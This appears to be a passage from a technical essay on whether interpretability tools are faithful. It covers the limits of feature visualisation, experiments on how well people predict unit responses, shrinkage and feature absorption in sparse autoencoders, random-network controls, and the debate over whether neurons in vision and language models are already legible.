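Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the outline and the fur are both perfect, and their minimum of 0 when both are absent, so their visualisations would be identical. But a cat's outline filled with elephant skin activates the outline-based unit at 0.9 and the fur-based unit at 0.1. Someone looking for a shortcut would want to know which unit relies on texture, and the visualisations cannot show this.

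Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows a function's maximum and minimum values and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its value for other inputs. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. No other way of using the same information has a better guarantee, because for any function, there is another with the same maximum and minimum for which the prediction is off by at least half the range somewhere. This holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that always rise or fall with each input. The same information also can't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

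The extremes do determine a function if it is constant or if it is a straight-line function of a single input, since two points fix a line. With two or more inputs, they don't determine even a linear function, as the example of outline and fur shows. If there is a known and low enough limit on how fast a function can change, the extremes show whether other values are closer to the maximum or the minimum, but not what those values are.

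A maximum and a minimum are only two points on a function, so drawing conclusions about the rest of it requires an assumption about its shape. The same difficulty arises in training, when many curves pass through the same three points. The theorem concerns the worst case, however. Trained networks may be much more regular than the functions for which the prediction fails, so visualisations may still be informative about them in practice.

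### Asking people to predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how informative feature visualisations are. Participants saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet, some that activated it strongly and some weakly. They then predicted which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were either visualisations made with the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet.

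The ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with visualisations, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would give. They were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right. A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ranking. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 65 per cent with a visualisation and 73 per cent with a photograph. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

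The 82 per cent shows that the theorem's worst case is not typical. But the researchers made the task as easy as they could by choosing one photograph from those that activated the channel most and one from those that activated it least. Real photographs also had an advantage as reference images, because they came from the same collection as the two photographs in the question. If a channel responds to fur, and most of its top photographs show dogs, a participant can choose the photograph of a dog and be right without learning that the channel does not respond to the rest of the animal.

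A later experiment found a much smaller advantage. In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested people with partly covered photographs, a task that Fel and colleagues later used to test MACO. The task requires people to know which part of a picture matters to the unit, rather than what kind of picture it prefers. Participants were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, 68 per cent with visualisations, and 66 to 67 per cent with alternatives such as photographs from the dataset. Both kinds of image helped a little, but visualisations had no clear advantage in showing what causes a unit to respond, which their supporters had expected to be their main strength.

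In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then asked whether better networks are easier to understand. They tested how well people could predict the responses of units in nine image models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, and some did worse.

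### Why realism is a poor test

None of these experiments judged a picture by its appearance. Many comparisons of visualisation methods do, at least partly, by measuring how close a picture is to real photographs or how often another classifier recognises the intended class.

Such scores can favour an unfaithful visualisation. In the earlier experiment with MNIST, one bright pixel in each training image revealed the digit. If a network relied only on this pixel, a faithful visualisation of its unit for "7" would be a single bright dot in the right place. The dot would look nothing like a handwritten digit, and no other classifier would recognise it. A method with a strong prior might instead return a well-formed 7, which would score well on both measures but hide the shortcut.

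The same would happen with a watermark, a metal token in an X-ray or the faint patterns behind some adversarial examples. Borowski and colleagues ask whether the features a network really uses might be imperceptible to people. Realism is a reasonable test only when the network relies on the same features as people do, and researchers often make visualisations to find out whether it does.

A more basic criticism is that feature visualisation is over-engineered. The plain method produces noise, so researchers added penalties, transformations and other constraints until the results looked meaningful. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, chose their settings by eye. If researchers keep only methods whose pictures people find intelligible, the pictures will be intelligible whether or not they are faithful to the network. Other critics object that interpretability research relies too much on intuition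 and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

Some of the constraints are justified because they remove known faults, such as the checkerboards that strided convolution adds to the gradient. MACO's pictures look more natural than those from the 2017 recipe, and they also helped people more on the task with covered photographs. The evidence in MACO's favour is that people's predictions improved, since a picture can become more realistic without improving them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas rather than to confirm them, and combining visualisations with other methods, including real examples.

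### Sparse autoencoders as a regularised search

For language models, many researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for directions in the network's activations rather than for inputs. The problem is the same as in feature visualisation, because many dictionaries of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well, and which one is found depends on the regulariser.

The reason for the dictionary is polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the network's features are overlapping directions, and each neuron takes part in many of them. The standard sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by minimising

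‖x − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where x is the list of activations, dⱼ is the direction of dictionary entry j, and zⱼ is how strongly that entry is active, which is never negative. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations with little total activity. Since the dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x has numbers, there would be endless ways to reconstruct x exactly without this penalty.

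The penalty also distorts what it finds. Suppose that a single feature is active with strength a, and the autoencoder has learned its direction perfectly. The cost is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at

z = a − λ/2

or at 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 disappears. This is shrinkage. Ridge regression also shrinks what it finds, but in proportion, so it never reduces a coefficient exactly to zero. The sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount, which is why it can switch entries off, and also why it takes a larger share of weak features than of strong ones. Some newer versions limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their strengths, and this avoids the systematic underestimate.

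Limiting the number of active entries does not prevent feature absorption, in which a specific entry takes over part of a more general one. Suppose a language model has one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Whenever "short" appears, both are active with a strength of 1. The autoencoder could represent them with two entries, at a penalty of 2λ. It could also reproduce the activations equally well with one entry that points halfway between the directions and has a strength of √2. This reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ and uses one active entry instead of two.

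The general entry then responds to most words that begin with S but not to "short". The model still registers the first letter of "short", but someone reading the dictionary might conclude that it doesn't, because the autoencoder has merged the two features. Better reconstruction would not reveal the mistake, since both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The preference for fewer active entries causes the merging, much as a preference for smooth images can erase real texture.

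### Features that researchers know in advance

A direct test of a sparse autoencoder is to give it data whose features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

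When every feature was equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth autoencoder, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. TopK fixes the number of active entries for each example, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit left less room for alternative solutions.

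In real networks, some features are far more common than others. When the artificial data reflected this, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. This follows from the objective, because a rarely active feature contributes little to the average reconstruction error. A dictionary can therefore score well while missing rare features, even though people often most want to detect rare behaviour.

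The experiment assumes that features are independent directions, as the superposition hypothesis does in its simplest form. Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations between features to make recovery harder, and absorption is one reason to agree.

### Random controls

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers compare autoencoders with controls that should fail. One option is to randomise the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 dictionary entries each on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one control, the directions of the entries had to stay close to their random starting values. The table compares this control with normal training on four common measures.

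| Measure | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of identifying a concept from single entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers had one language model describe what the texts that activated an entry had in common, then scored the description by how well another model could use it to predict which new texts would activate the entry. To test editing, they changed the entries active on a word such as "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed the city in another country but still gave the right language for it.

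The differences are small, but "near random" allows a good deal of learning. The directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

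Stricter controls did worse on some measures. When the directions could not change at all, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, and editing success fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When the researchers instead fixed the part that decides which texts activate each entry, only about 30 per cent of entries had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. Training therefore does find something that random directions lack. The weakest measure was how well a single entry could identify a concept. In one setting, completely random directions matched normal training on this measure, at 0.70, because among tens of thousands of entries a few will match almost any concept by chance.

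Another test randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. As a negative control, they gave trained models a new random input vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

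Automatic descriptions scored about as well for many of the random models as for the trained ones, and much better than for the negative control, which was close to chance. The gap between random and trained models was wider for the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. A good score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

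The features themselves did differ between the random and trained models, but averages over many features had hidden this. In the random models, most features responded to one or a few words, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if these layers represent more abstract ideas.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure that text already has. Each word is rare, and a random network still turns the same word into similar activations. An entry that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe and describes the activations correctly, but it comes from the data. In an earlier study of chess, where useful concepts need not be rare, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Random networks may therefore be a more useful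 control for some data than for others.

### Are neurons already readable?

Sparse autoencoders are necessary only if a network's own neurons are a poor guide to its features. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped establish the view that neurons are a poor guide, but now rejects it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that neurons are mostly legible, and that architectural faults and weak tools had made them look otherwise.

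Researchers had found hardly any interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception-V1. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in a smaller network covered broader categories, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller network should instead have packed unrelated features into the same neurons.

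Cammarata also reinterprets well-known examples. One neuron in the original network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another case, a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as though the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata, who helped discover this, now says that no later part of the network uses that combination.

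Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools. One older tool used only the words before a neuron's response, so it did not reveal that the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word.

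When a neuron still seems to detect several things, Cammarata often finds that one grew out of another during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such histories make the mixture less arbitrary, but they also make it harder to decide whether two things are unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on this decision and on how many weak activations are included. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

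In BERT, random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, so the share of neurons with a recognisable theme is hard to interpret without the share for random directions. Testing whether a description predicts what a neuron does is more informative.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

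Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because almost any description of a topic would rule out most random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair, but only where the neuron was strongly active. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

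### Responses to the essay

According to the same news summary, several researchers were sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

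*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear description, a person cannot follow an explanation that involves 286,000 of them.

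The same study found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire had left the model's shared expert, which is always active, untouched. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to an expert. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

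*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of Cammarata's case. It examines what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. It added "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only if its output is ignored. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

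Evidence from image models is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to early layers of the network that Cammarata's essay discusses. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts and revealed detectors for curves that the known curve-detecting neurons did not cover. These detectors fill gaps in a regular series, so they are unlikely to be random artefacts, but this does not prove that later layers use them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that newer image models are no easier to predict than GoogLeNet is some evidence against the claim that architectural improvements make neurons legible. However, their test depended on how well people could use example images, and part of Cammarata's point is that such tools were too weak.

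Both sides may be right about different parts of a language model. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features probably share overlapping directions in this stream because space there is scarce. The neurons sit outside the stream, in separate blocks that read from it, and Linsefors expects little superposition there because it would cause too much interference. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. These autoencoders could therefore still be needed even if neurons are legible, and their failures do not show that neurons are legible.

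The assumption that features are directions is also open to question. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was added to the activations. Hewitt also found two vectors that each produced one task but, added together, produced an unrelated one. If directions generally behaved like this, a dictionary that gives each direction one meaning would be wrong however well it reconstructed the activations. But Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, as others find adversarial examples, so they may reflect what a network can be made to do more than the directions it uses on ordinary text.
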